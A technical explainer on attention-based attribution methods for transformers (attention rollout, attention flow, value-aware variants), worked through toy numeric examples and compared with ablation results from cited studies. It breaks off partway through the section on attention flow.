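# Attention rollout, attention flow and gradient-weighted attention: how they score tokens and heads, and how well the scores match ablation

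## Attention weights, attribution scores and ablation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a position in a sequence. For each position it keeps a list of numbers, called the position's state, which it updates at each layer. Positions exchange information through attention, which gives each position a weighted average of information from the positions in the sequence. The weights sum to 1 and are easy to print out, so researchers have long been inclined to read them as explanations, taking a weight of 0.7 on a word, for example, as a sign that the word mattered.

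Attention weights are an unreliable guide to importance because each one measures only how much one position draws from another at one layer, and the information can change considerably before and after that step. Several methods try to derive a better measure of importance from the weights. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices across layers. Attention flow treats the weights as capacities in a flow network and computes the maximum flow. Attention-times-gradient multiplies each weight by the derivative of the output with respect to it, and ATTATTR (self-attention attribution) accumulates such derivatives as the attention rises from zero to its actual value. The usual way to test these methods is to remove tokens or heads and measure how the output changes.

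### What a transformer layer computes

The standard account comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the architecture. An attention head multiplies each position's state by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To find how strongly position i draws from position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. A softmax then exponentiates the results for position i and divides each by their sum, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. These numbers form row i of the head's attention matrix A. The head's output at position i is the average of the value vectors, weighted by that row:

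output(i) = A(i,1) · v(1) + A(i,2) · v(2) + … + A(i,n) · v(n)

For all positions at once, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V.

A layer runs several heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, each with vectors of 64 numbers, while the full state has 512. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, the output projection. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding the products. The layer's attention output is therefore a sum with one term per head, which is why it makes sense to speak of removing a single head.

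The attention matrix doesn't show the effects of three other parts of the transformer. The residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a position keeps its earlier state even if the head gives it no weight. Layer normalization rescales the sum to a standard size, so the effect of one contribution depends on how large the others are. The feed-forward layer applies two linear maps, with a nonlinear step between them, to each position separately, and can amplify, cancel or rewrite the information that attention has moved there.

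### A small example

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular to agree with "key", but "cabinets" is closer to the verb and favors a plural. The classifier makes its prediction from the final state of an extra token called CLS.

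The running example is a toy version of this task with invented numbers. It has three positions ("key", "cabinets" and CLS) and two layers with one head each. Every state is a single number, where positive means evidence for a singular verb, and the inputs are 2, −1 and 0. The value that a position passes on is simply its state. There is no normalization and no feed-forward layer. Each layer outputs half of the position's own state plus half of the attention mix, which is also how Abnar and Zuidema represent attention together with the residual connection. (The token "key" has nothing to do with key vectors.)

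| Position | Input | Layer 1 weights on "key", "cabinets", CLS | Attention mix | State after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| "cabinets" | −1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| CLS | 0 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

In layer 2 only the CLS row matters, because the output comes from CLS alone. That row is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the attention mix is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.66. Adding half of this to half of the CLS state gives 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28, so the toy model slightly favours the singular.

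### Scoring and removing tokens

An attribution score estimates how much a part of the input or model matters to a given output. The part may be a token, a head, or an attention link, which is one entry in a head's attention matrix. Ablation means removing or replacing such a part and measuring how much the output changes. Attribution scores are faithful to the extent that they reflect what drives the output, and ablation is the most direct check of faithfulness available.

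Researchers use scores instead of ablating everything mostly because ablation takes more computation. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 144 heads, few enough to ablate one at a time. But in a sentence of 20 tokens, each head has 210 links, because each token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens. That makes 30,240 links in all, and ablating each one takes a separate run of the model. A single run produces the attention weights for every link.

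To ablate tokens, Abnar and Zuidema used a method they call blank-out, which replaces each input token in turn with a neutral "unknown" token and measures the change in the probability of the correct class. In the toy model, the neutral input is 0. Blanking "key" lowers the output from 0.28 to −0.32, so the word contributes +0.60. Blanking "cabinets" raises the output from 0.28 to 0.60, so it contributes −0.32. Blanking CLS changes nothing because its input is already 0, even though everything in the example passes through the CLS position to reach the output.

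These three numbers are the true effects in the example only because the example is so simple. The attention weights stay fixed when a token is blanked out, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the contributions add up to it exactly: 0.60 − 0.32 + 0 = 0.28. In a real transformer, the blank token has its own query and key, so the attention weights shift, and the effects of blanking out tokens separately need not add up to the output. A sentence with a blank in it may also be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the measured change may be a response to the blank itself. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, calls ablation the ground truth but lists "unnatural inputs" as its drawback.

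### Removing a link

There are two ways to cut one attention link, and they can give effects with opposite signs. Link zeroing sets the weight to zero after the softmax and leaves the rest of the row unchanged, so the row sums to less than 1. Link masking sets the query-key score to minus infinity before the softmax, as Vaswani and colleagues did to stop positions from attending to later ones. This also makes the blocked weight zero, but the remaining weights grow so that the row still sums to 1.

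Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the others, which is equivalent to masking. They rescaled because the missing weight would otherwise shrink the resulting average towards zero, in a way that never occurred during training.

The layer 2 link from CLS to "cabinets" has a weight of 0.4. Zeroing it removes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 from the output, which falls to 0.24, so the link looks mildly helpful. Masking it turns the row into (2/3, 0, 1/3). Most of the freed weight goes to "key" and the output rises to 0.43, so the link now looks harmful, with an effect of −0.15. In general, if a link has weight a and carries the value v, and m is the attention mix before the cut, zeroing lowers the mix by a·v. Masking lowers it by a(v − m)/(1 − a), which means the mix rises when v is smaller than m. Zeroing therefore measures how much the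 link contributed, while masking measures whether its value was above or below the weighted average of its row. Either quantity may be useful, but a score that agrees with one may not agree with the other.

### Removing a head

Correct head ablation replaces a head's output before the attention block's output projection. It is easy to zero a head-sized slice of the block's final output by mistake, but the projection has mixed the heads by then, so the slice contains part of every head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with zeroing the slice before the projection, using a simple copying task on GPT-2 small. Across the 144 heads, the effects under the two procedures had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

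The measured effect of ablating a head also depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation inserts its output on another input drawn at random. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the first two by splitting a head's output into its average and the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. In the toy model, zeroing the layer 2 head changes the output from 0.28 to −0.05, an effect of 0.33. If the head's average output at CLS over many sentences were 0.5, mean ablation would leave an output of 0.20, an effect of only 0.08.

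A head that always writes roughly the same vector can thus appear important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that later layers have adapted to the constant part of the head's output. Removing that part can disrupt components that are unrelated to the head's function.

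Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablating a head. Deletion is the loss of the head's information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by passing a misleading or incoherent replacement value to later layers. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement that hurts performance least. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, since a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives someone an apple, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing.

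The choice of ablation method also changes how components rank. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one produced by a hand-built replacement, the component's output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation. Their reference ranking is open to dispute, but the similar scores for mean and resample ablation fit with *Successor Heads* (2023), where switching from mean to resampled replacement made little difference to the results.

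*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the mean replacements that were practical to run barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper sensibly treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when their output is removed completely. All these replacements can also understate a head's contribution if the rest of the model compensates for its absence, an effect called self-repair.

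### The dispute of 2019

Three papers from 2019 still frame the debate about raw attention weights. All three studied text classifiers and similar models rather than transformers. These models had an attention layer on top of an encoder, typically a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, removed words one at a time and compared the resulting changes in the model's output with the attention weights. The average rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.44 depending on the dataset, where 0 means no agreement. They also showed that one can often swap in very different weights and get the same prediction. In one negative film review, moving the model's attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01.

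Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test, which checked only whether the weights correctly ranked the inputs to the attention layer itself, not the original words. In their main model, which attends over the sentences of a document, erasing the top-weighted sentence usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class. Some of this must be redundancy, as they note, since a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences. Redundancy cannot explain their other main result, which came from erasing inputs one after another until the prediction changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking the inputs by gradient required fewer erasures than ranking them by attention weight far more often than it required more.

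Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) defended attention in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the swapped weights. They argued that a trained model computes its weights with parts trained together with the rest of the model, so it would never produce weights invented separately for each text. They also found it unsurprising that different weights can give the same output in a classifier that reduces 179 weights to one number.

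In their most informative experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the trained attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the task of detecting diabetes in hospital records, this network had an F1 score of 0.753 (1 is perfect) with the trained weights and 0.404 with uniform ones. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions using different attention. The trained weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task. The experiment does not show whether those words drove the original model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer depends on whether one wants an explanation that is plausible to a reader or one that is faithful to the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit them with arguing that only causal intervention can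 settle the question, but they did not go that far.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to transformers, but the diagnosis does apply. Both critical papers suggest that the encoder may be the cause, because it blends information from neighbouring words before attention weighs them. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that does no blending, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A transformer blends at every layer. In the toy model, the "cabinets" position gives 80 percent of its layer 1 attention to "key", so its state entering layer 2 is +0.2, which is evidence for a singular verb. The CLS row of layer 2 then puts 0.4 on "key" and 0.4 on "cabinets", but these equal weights don't mean that the two words contributed equally or in the same direction.

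## Attention rollout: multiplying attention matrices through the layers

Attention rollout traces the blended states of the upper layers back to the input tokens. In the toy model, part of the 0.4 attention weight that CLS gives to the "cabinets" position in layer 2 belongs to "key", because that position already contains information from "key" after layer 1. Abnar and Zuidema proposed computing all these shares at once by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers.

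### The formula

The first step is to average the attention matrices of a layer's heads into a single matrix W. The second is to account for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write a layer's effect on the states V as V + WV, which equals (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The rows of W + I sum to 2, so they halve it:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The rollout of a model with L layers is then the product

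R = A(L) · A(L−1) · … · A(1)

Row i of R scores each input token as a source for position i at the top of the model. The entries in each row of every A are non-negative and sum to 1, so the same is true of R. Each rollout score is therefore a non-negative share of a fixed total.

Multiplying the matrices sums over paths through the layers. A path from the final CLS state down to an input token picks one position at each layer in between, and its weight is the product of the entries of A along the path. If we read each entry as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another, the product is the proportion that passes along the whole path, and the sum over paths is the total proportion that passes from the token to the final CLS state.

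In the toy model, the layer 1 rows of A are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for "key", (0.4, 0.6, 0) for "cabinets" and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for CLS. The CLS row of layer 2 is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Nine paths lead down from CLS, three to each token:

| Position passed through after layer 1 | Path to "key" | Path to "cabinets" | Path to CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" (0.2) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "cabinets" (0.2) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0 |
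| CLS (0.6) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Rollout score | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The paths can also be grouped by how many times they use attention instead of the residual connection, as in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025). With two layers, the product is a quarter of I + W(1) + W(2) + W(2)W(1). The I term is the path that never uses attention, and it contributes 0.25 of the 0.38 that CLS receives. The W(2)W(1) term covers the paths that use attention twice. Its CLS row alone is (0.60, 0.28, 0.12), which would rank "key" first.

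The balance between short and long paths depends heavily on depth. With weights of one half, each added layer halves the share of the path that avoids attention altogether. In a 36-layer model, the average path uses attention 18 times, and the paths that use it at most once together have less than a billionth of the total score. The evidence below suggests that real 36-layer models are not like this.

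### Heads and cost

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, and the average has remained the standard choice. PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models, supports only the average. Taking the largest weight across heads would bring out a pattern that one head has, and taking the smallest would bring out a pattern that all heads share, but the rows would then need rescaling to sum to 1. Two heads with the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), a maximum of (0.9, 0.9) and a minimum of (0.1, 0.1). After rescaling, all three are (0.5, 0.5), which hides that the heads favor different tokens. Averaging also weights every head equally, including heads whose output is close to zero.

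A single head can have its own rollout, with some care. It makes no sense to multiply the matrices of head 3 through all the layers, because each layer mixes the outputs of its heads before the next one starts. Abnar and Zuidema therefore keep the heads apart only in the layer of interest. They multiply the matrix of head k in layer l by the ordinary, head-averaged rollout of the layers underneath:

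R(l, k) = A(l, k) · A(l−1) · … · A(1)

Using the toy layer 2 head's raw weights here, without the identity term, gives a CLS row of (0.50, 0.34, 0.16). Multiplying this row by the inputs 2, −1 and 0 gives 0.66, exactly the attention mix that the head produces. So a per-head rollout describes which tokens a head draws on, but it can't rank heads by importance, because each head's row sums to 1 however little the head adds to the output.

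Computing only the CLS row of the rollout matrix R takes about d·n² operations for n tokens and d layers, which is the complexity Abnar and Zuidema state. The calculation starts with the CLS row of the top layer and multiplies it by each lower layer's matrix in turn, with about n² operations per multiplication. Computing all of R by ordinary matrix multiplication takes about d·n³ operations.

Memory is the larger burden for long texts, because working down from the last layer requires keeping every layer's attention matrices until the end of the run. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads processing 2,048 tokens produces 4.3 billion attention weights, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Averaging the heads as soon as each layer finishes cuts this to 0.27 gigabytes. Many fast implementations of attention never write out the full matrix, so users have to switch to a slower one.

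### What the scores leave out

The example's scores don't match the effects of blanking each token. CLS ranks first with 0.38, although blanking it changes nothing. "Cabinets" ranks above "key", although blanking "key" has nearly twice the effect. The scores also don't show that these two words push the output in opposite directions.

Multiplying each score by the token's input removes all three errors. The products are 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 for "key", 0.32 × (−1) = −0.32 for "cabinets" and 0.38 × 0 = 0 for CLS, which are exactly the blank-out effects. The rollout weights therefore describe the mixing correctly in this model. They are the coefficients in a weighted sum, and the errors come from treating them as the terms, which are the coefficients multiplied by the inputs.

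This repair works only because the toy model is linear once the attention weights are fixed, and because a position passes on its state unchanged. A formula in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to networks with one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward layers. The output at position i is the sum, over the input tokens, of each token's attention-only rollout weight times its input vector, with every input vector multiplied by the same chain of value matrices. The weights can therefore be separated from the content. This separation fails with several heads, because each head has its own value matrix. It also fails with residual connections, because a path that skips a layer also skips that layer's value matrix. Two shares of "key" that reach the top by different routes may then arrive as quite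 different vectors, and could even cancel.

Rollout therefore omits a good deal of what the model computes:

- The value vectors. A large weight on a tiny vector moves almost nothing.
- The output projection, which can turn a head's output into a direction that the classifier ignores, or set it against the output of another head.
- Normalization and the feed-forward layers.
- The sign of a contribution. In one sentence that Abnar and Zuidema's model classified correctly, rollout gave high scores both to the subject, "article", and to "systems", the noun that favors the wrong verb form.
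- The answer under consideration. The scores for "is" and for "are" after "the key to the cabinets" are the same. PyHealth's rollout function accepts a target class as an argument, for compatibility with the library's other methods, and then ignores it.

The last two omissions are the main reason for bringing in gradients, which have a sign and belong to a particular output.

### Why the rows grow alike

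Another weakness of rollout is that the rows of R tend to become more similar with each added layer. Each multiplication replaces the rows of the matrix on the right with weighted averages of them, and these averages differ less from one another than the original rows do.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with a standard tool from the theory of Markov chains, the Dobrushin coefficient. For two rows, add up the absolute differences between their entries and halve the sum. The result is the share of the weight that one would have to move to turn one row into the other. The Dobrushin coefficient κ of a matrix P is the largest such value over all pairs of rows:

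κ(P) = ½ · max over i, k of Σⱼ |P(i,j) − P(k,j)|

κ is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. In layer 1 of the toy model, the rows for "key" and CLS are furthest apart, so κ is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7.

The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, so two layers with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.6 have a combined coefficient of at most 0.42. When the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. For d tokens and a coefficient of κ, the absolute differences between any row and the average row add up to at most 2κ(d−1)/d. A matrix whose rows are all equal has rank one, which is why Biccari and colleagues speak of a rank-one regime.

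The residual term limits how fast this can happen. Half the weight in each row of A goes to the position itself, so two rows always differ somewhere. Biccari and colleagues prove that the coefficient of a single layer can't be lower than (d−2)/(2(d−1)), which is close to one half for long inputs. The coefficient of the product need not fall to zero if the attention rows of successive layers stay far enough apart, so whether it does in trained models has to be measured.

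They measured it in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token per variable. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers, each three times from different random starting points. The coefficient of the rollout, averaged over the test set, fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.012 with 7, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. Models of every depth explained about 69 percent of the variance in age.

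These numbers are close to what the formula alone would produce. If every position attended equally to itself and all the others, the coefficient would be ½ to the power of the number of layers: 0.125 for 3 layers, 0.00049 for 11 and 0.00000095 for 20. The measured values are 1.4 to 1.8 times as large. The fall probably isn't something these models learned, although Biccari and colleagues didn't measure the coefficient in untrained models. The profile that the rows converge to does reflect training. It differed from a uniform profile by 0.13 to 0.16 in summed absolute differences in trained models, against 0.018 in untrained ones. The difference in trained models is still modest, equivalent to moving 7 or 8 percent of the weight.

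Nearly equal rows are a serious problem for explaining a language model, because rollout then gives almost the same scores for every position, even though each position predicts a different next token. Once the lower layers' product has identical rows, multiplying it by another attention matrix leaves it unchanged, because each new row is a weighted average of identical rows. The attention in the upper layers then has no influence on the scores, however much it matters to the prediction.

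Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads across tokens, not as a causal explanation or a faithful attribution. In their models, the six variables with the highest rollout scores overlapped substantially with the top six from a gradient-based method, but the full rankings were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that only interventions could establish whether the highly ranked variables matter to the predictions. That seems right, and it would apply at least as strongly to a language model.

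### The pull towards the first token

The models in Biccari and colleagues' study let every token attend to every other. Most large language models use a causal mask, which stops positions from attending to later ones. With this mask, the common row puts all its weight on the first position. That position can attend only to itself, so its row of A is always (1, 0, 0, …) and it keeps any share it receives, while every other position passes some of its share back to earlier ones.

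In a three-token example, each position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. With the residual term, the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.17, 0.17, 0.67). The last row of the rollout is (0.32, 0.24, 0.44) after two layers, (0.73, 0.18, 0.09) after six and (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) after twelve. The first token's advantage over the second comes entirely from the causal mask, since no position that can attend to both gives the first more attention.

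Wu and colleagues prove a general version for attention without residual connections. If the query and key matrices and the accumulated products of the value matrices stay bounded, the rollout weight on the first token tends to 1 as layers are added, and the weight on every later token shrinks exponentially. The proof relies on softmax never producing an exact zero, so some weight always passes to earlier tokens. Restricting each position to a short window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. If the mask lets all positions attend to a prefix of K tokens, the weight concentrates on those K tokens instead of on the first alone.

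Abnar and Zuidema used a model without a causal mask in their experiments, and warned that rollout would be biased towards initial tokens in a model with one. They advised normalizing first by how much of the input each position can attend to, but gave no formula. One possibility would be to divide each score by the score that uniform attention would produce, here 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 for two layers. This would work poorly in deep models, where uniform attention gives later tokens scores close to zero, making the ratios unstable.

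The bias is worse in trained language models because many of them have an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that draws a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* attributes the strong similarity between rollouts of different texts to sinks, and illustrates this with Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small open models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Heads therefore put a large weight on a vector that contributes little, and rollout counts only the weight.

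The drift isn't always visible in practice. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried rollout on two models with causal masks, the language model GPT-J and MAGMA, which describes images. They appended the target answer to the prompt and used only the attention from the answer's positions. On images, the scores were concentrated on the last two patches, not the first. They suggest the causal mask as a possible cause but didn't test this. Learned attention can be far from uniform, and a theorem about unlimited depth doesn't necessarily describe a model with a few dozen layers. Rollout also did poorly on a question-answering dataset, where an average of 23 percent of its score fell on the passage that annotators had marked as containing the answer. The average was 74 percent for Deiseroth and colleagues' own method, which dampens the attention to each token and measures the change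 in the output.

### The fixed weight of one half

The residual connection should counteract the drift because it keeps information where it is, but with a weight of one half it does so only weakly. There is little reason to choose one half, which assumes that the attention output and the existing state are equally large. In a real transformer, their sizes can differ greatly, and the ratio varies from layer to layer.

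Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the constant with a weight λ for each layer:

A = (1 − λ)I + λW

Abnar and Zuidema use λ = 0.5 in every layer, and Wu and colleagues use λ = 1. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, as layers are added without limit, every token keeps some of its own share if the sum of the λ values stays finite, but everything collapses onto the first token if the sum grows without bound. The sum grows without bound for any fixed positive λ, so the residual term in the standard formula delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The proof relies on assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, including a minimum attention weight that holds at every depth.

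The three-token example shows how much λ matters. With twelve layers of the same uniform causal attention, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 changes the last row from (0.94, 0.05, 0.01) to (0.36, 0.21, 0.44). The middle token now has the lowest score, where previously the last token did.

Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ from a real model by comparing the lengths of three vectors during an ordinary run: the state before the attention step (x), the attention output (a) and their sum (x + a).

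λ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

This is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory that splits a joint result by averaging what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If a points the same way as x and is a tenth as long, λ is (1.1 + 0.1 − 1)/2.2, or about 0.09. If a is as long as x and at right angles to it, λ is 0.5, the value the standard formula uses everywhere.

They then tested which rule best predicts how influence is spread across input positions in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For 1,000 texts of 256 tokens, they used gradients to measure how sensitive the predicted next token was to each input position, and averaged the results into one profile per model. They compared each rollout with this profile using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the score must move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction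 of the text's length. They repeated this on two other collections of text, for 30 comparisons in all.

The average distance was 0.62 with no residual term, 0.60 with the standard weight of one half and 0.09 with the measured weights. A distance of 0.60 means the score is typically more than half the text's length away from where it should be. In these models, the standard weight was barely better than leaving the residual connection out. Using blank-out instead of gradients gave nearly the same distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The gradient and blank-out profiles differed from each other by 0.06, so the measured weights left little room for improvement.

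On longer texts, Wikipedia passages of 2,048 tokens, the measured weights were still the best in all ten models, but only slightly so in three of the smaller ones. In BLOOM-7B1, for example, the distance was 0.15 with the standard weight and 0.14 with the measured ones. The standard weight still failed badly in the deeper models, with a distance of 0.74 in the 64-layer version of Qwen2.5.

Herasimchyk and colleagues obtained more persuasive evidence by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. Before measuring, they used the formula to predict whether the influence of the earliest and latest tokens would rise or fall. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although in four cases the measured change was too small to distinguish from zero. The changes were generally smaller than predicted, probably because later layers adapt to the altered states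 while the calculation holds the attention matrices fixed.

This supports using a version of rollout to explain position bias, a purpose that Abnar and Zuidema didn't have in mind. The profiles are averages over many texts and describe positions rather than words. For half the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention matrices and kept only the mask and the models' fixed penalty for distance. The resulting scores don't depend on what the text contains, yet they still matched the measured profile. The match is impressive, but it gives no reason to think that rollout can identify the important word in a given sentence.

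The measured profiles also suggest that the advice to normalize the bias away goes too far. In most of the models they were U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end of the text than in the middle. Early tokens' advantage over middle ones is far smaller than standard rollout implies, but removing the first token's entire advantage would understate its influence.

### Putting the value vectors back

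A better residual weight does nothing about the missing value vectors. Several methods restore them within each layer and then multiply the layers together as before. They all start from the vector that position j actually contributes to position i:

c(i,j) = Σₕ Wₕ(i,j) · vₕ(j) · Oₕ

Here Wₕ is the attention matrix of head h, vₕ(j) is the head's value vector at position j, and Oₕ is the head's slice of the output projection. The heads' outputs are added as vectors, so they can reinforce or cancel one another, and averaging the attention weights can't capture this.

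In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the simplest version, which replaces the weight with the length of the vector, ‖c(i,j)‖. In BERT, a language model without a causal mask, they found that separator tokens and punctuation receive heavy attention but contribute short vectors. Attention sinks in newer models similarly have small value vectors, so a norm-based score discounts both kinds of token.

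GlobEnc, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the position's own state to c(i,i), so vector lengths determine the residual connection's weight instead of a constant one half. It then carries each contribution through layer normalization, which is linear once its scaling factor is fixed at the value from the actual run. Writing N for that linear operation and x(i) for the state before the layer, the contribution is ‖N(c(i,j))‖ for j ≠ i and ‖N(c(i,i) + x(i))‖ for the position itself. GlobEnc treats the residual connection and normalization around the feed-forward layer the same way, but leaves out the feed-forward computation. It then rescales each row to sum to 1 and multiplies the layers' matrices as in rollout. The resulting scores agreed with gradient-based scores much better than rollout from raw weights did.

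In the toy model, the corresponding calculation multiplies each entry of A by the size of the state it applies to, then rescales the rows. The CLS row of layer 2 becomes (0.75, 0.10, 0.15), and the product of the two layers is (0.82, 0.18, 0). This ranks the tokens correctly and gives CLS a score of zero, but the score for "key" is too high. "Key" accounts for only 65 percent of the summed absolute blank-out effects, and "cabinets" for 35 percent. The error arises because lengths don't reflect cancellation. Inside the "cabinets" position, contributions of +0.8 and −0.6 largely cancel to leave 0.2, but each still gets a large share when measured by length.

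ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà also published in 2022, deals with cancellation by asking how close a contribution comes to the final result. Let y(i) be the layer's output at position i and T(i,j) the part of it that comes from position j, with the residual connection included. The score is

max(0, ‖y(i)‖₁ − ‖y(i) − T(i,j)‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each row again gets rescaled to sum to 1 before the layers are multiplied. A contribution scores highly if taking it away would leave little of the output. One that works against the output scores zero.

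Clipping at zero removes evidence against the prediction from the scores, and it can even reduce every score to zero. In layer 1 of the toy model, "key" contributes +0.8 to the "cabinets" position and "cabinets" contributes −0.6, for a total of 0.2. Removing either one leaves a value larger in magnitude than 0.2, so both score zero. States with hundreds of entries will rarely cancel so completely, but the example shows that the score measures how much a contribution resembles the output, which isn't quite the same as how far it is responsible for the output.

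Herasimchyk and colleagues recently built on this idea in their own work. Five of their ten models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In these models, removing the content from attention also removes the position. They therefore built the attention matrices with a score like ALTI's, applied to the attention output alone, and added the residual connection separately through λ. This shows how much the value vectors help without a better residual weight. On the main set of texts, with the value-aware matrices and λ fixed at one half, the distance to the measured profile was still between 0.57 and 0.60. With the measured λ, it fell to between 0.09 and 0.12. For these averaged position profiles, including the value vectors was not enough when the residual weight was wrong. GlobEnc and ALTI avoid this problem because both calculate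 the residual connection's share from the vectors themselves.

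## Attention flow: attention weights as capacities in a maximum-flow problem

Attention flow, the second method in Abnar and Zuidema's paper, treats an attention weight as the most information that a link could carry, whereas rollout treats it as the exact share that passes along the link. A token's attention flow score is the largest amount that could pass between that token and the model's final state.

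### Flow networks and the attention graph

A flow network is a set of nodes with one-way edges between them. Each edge has a capacity, like the width of a pipe. One node is the source and another is the sink. A flow assigns an amount f(u,v) to the edge from u to v and obeys two rules:

- Capacity: no edge carries more than it can hold, so 0 ≤ f(u,v) ≤ c(u,v).
- Conservation: at every node except the source and the sink, the amount flowing in equals the amount flowing out.

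The value of a flow is the total amount leaving the source, and a maximum flow has the largest possible value. A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates the source from the sink. No flow's value can exceed the total capacity of a cut, and by the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum value equals the smallest capacity of any cut.

The attention graph takes five steps to build and use:

1. Create one node for each position at each level, from the input tokens to the final states. With d layers and n tokens, this gives n(d + 1) nodes.
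2. Average the heads of each layer and add the residual connection, which gives the same matrices A = 0.5W + 0.5I as in rollout.
3. Draw an edge from each position i to each position j one level below it, with the entry A(i,j) of that layer as its capacity.
4. Take the final state of interest as the source and one input token as the sink, and compute the maximum flow. Its value is the token's score.
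5. Repeat step 4 for every other token.

The edges run from output to input, against the direction of the computation, but reversing them all would leave every score unchanged.

A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge, so its weight is the smallest capacity along it, where rollout would take the product. In the toy model, the path from the final CLS state through the "key" position to the token "key" has capacities of 0.2 and 0.8. Its weight is 0.2 in attention flow and 0.16 in rollout. The nine paths give these scores:

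| Position passed through after layer 1 | Path to "key" | Path to "cabinets" | Path to CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" (0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "cabinets" (0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CLS (0.6) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Flow score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

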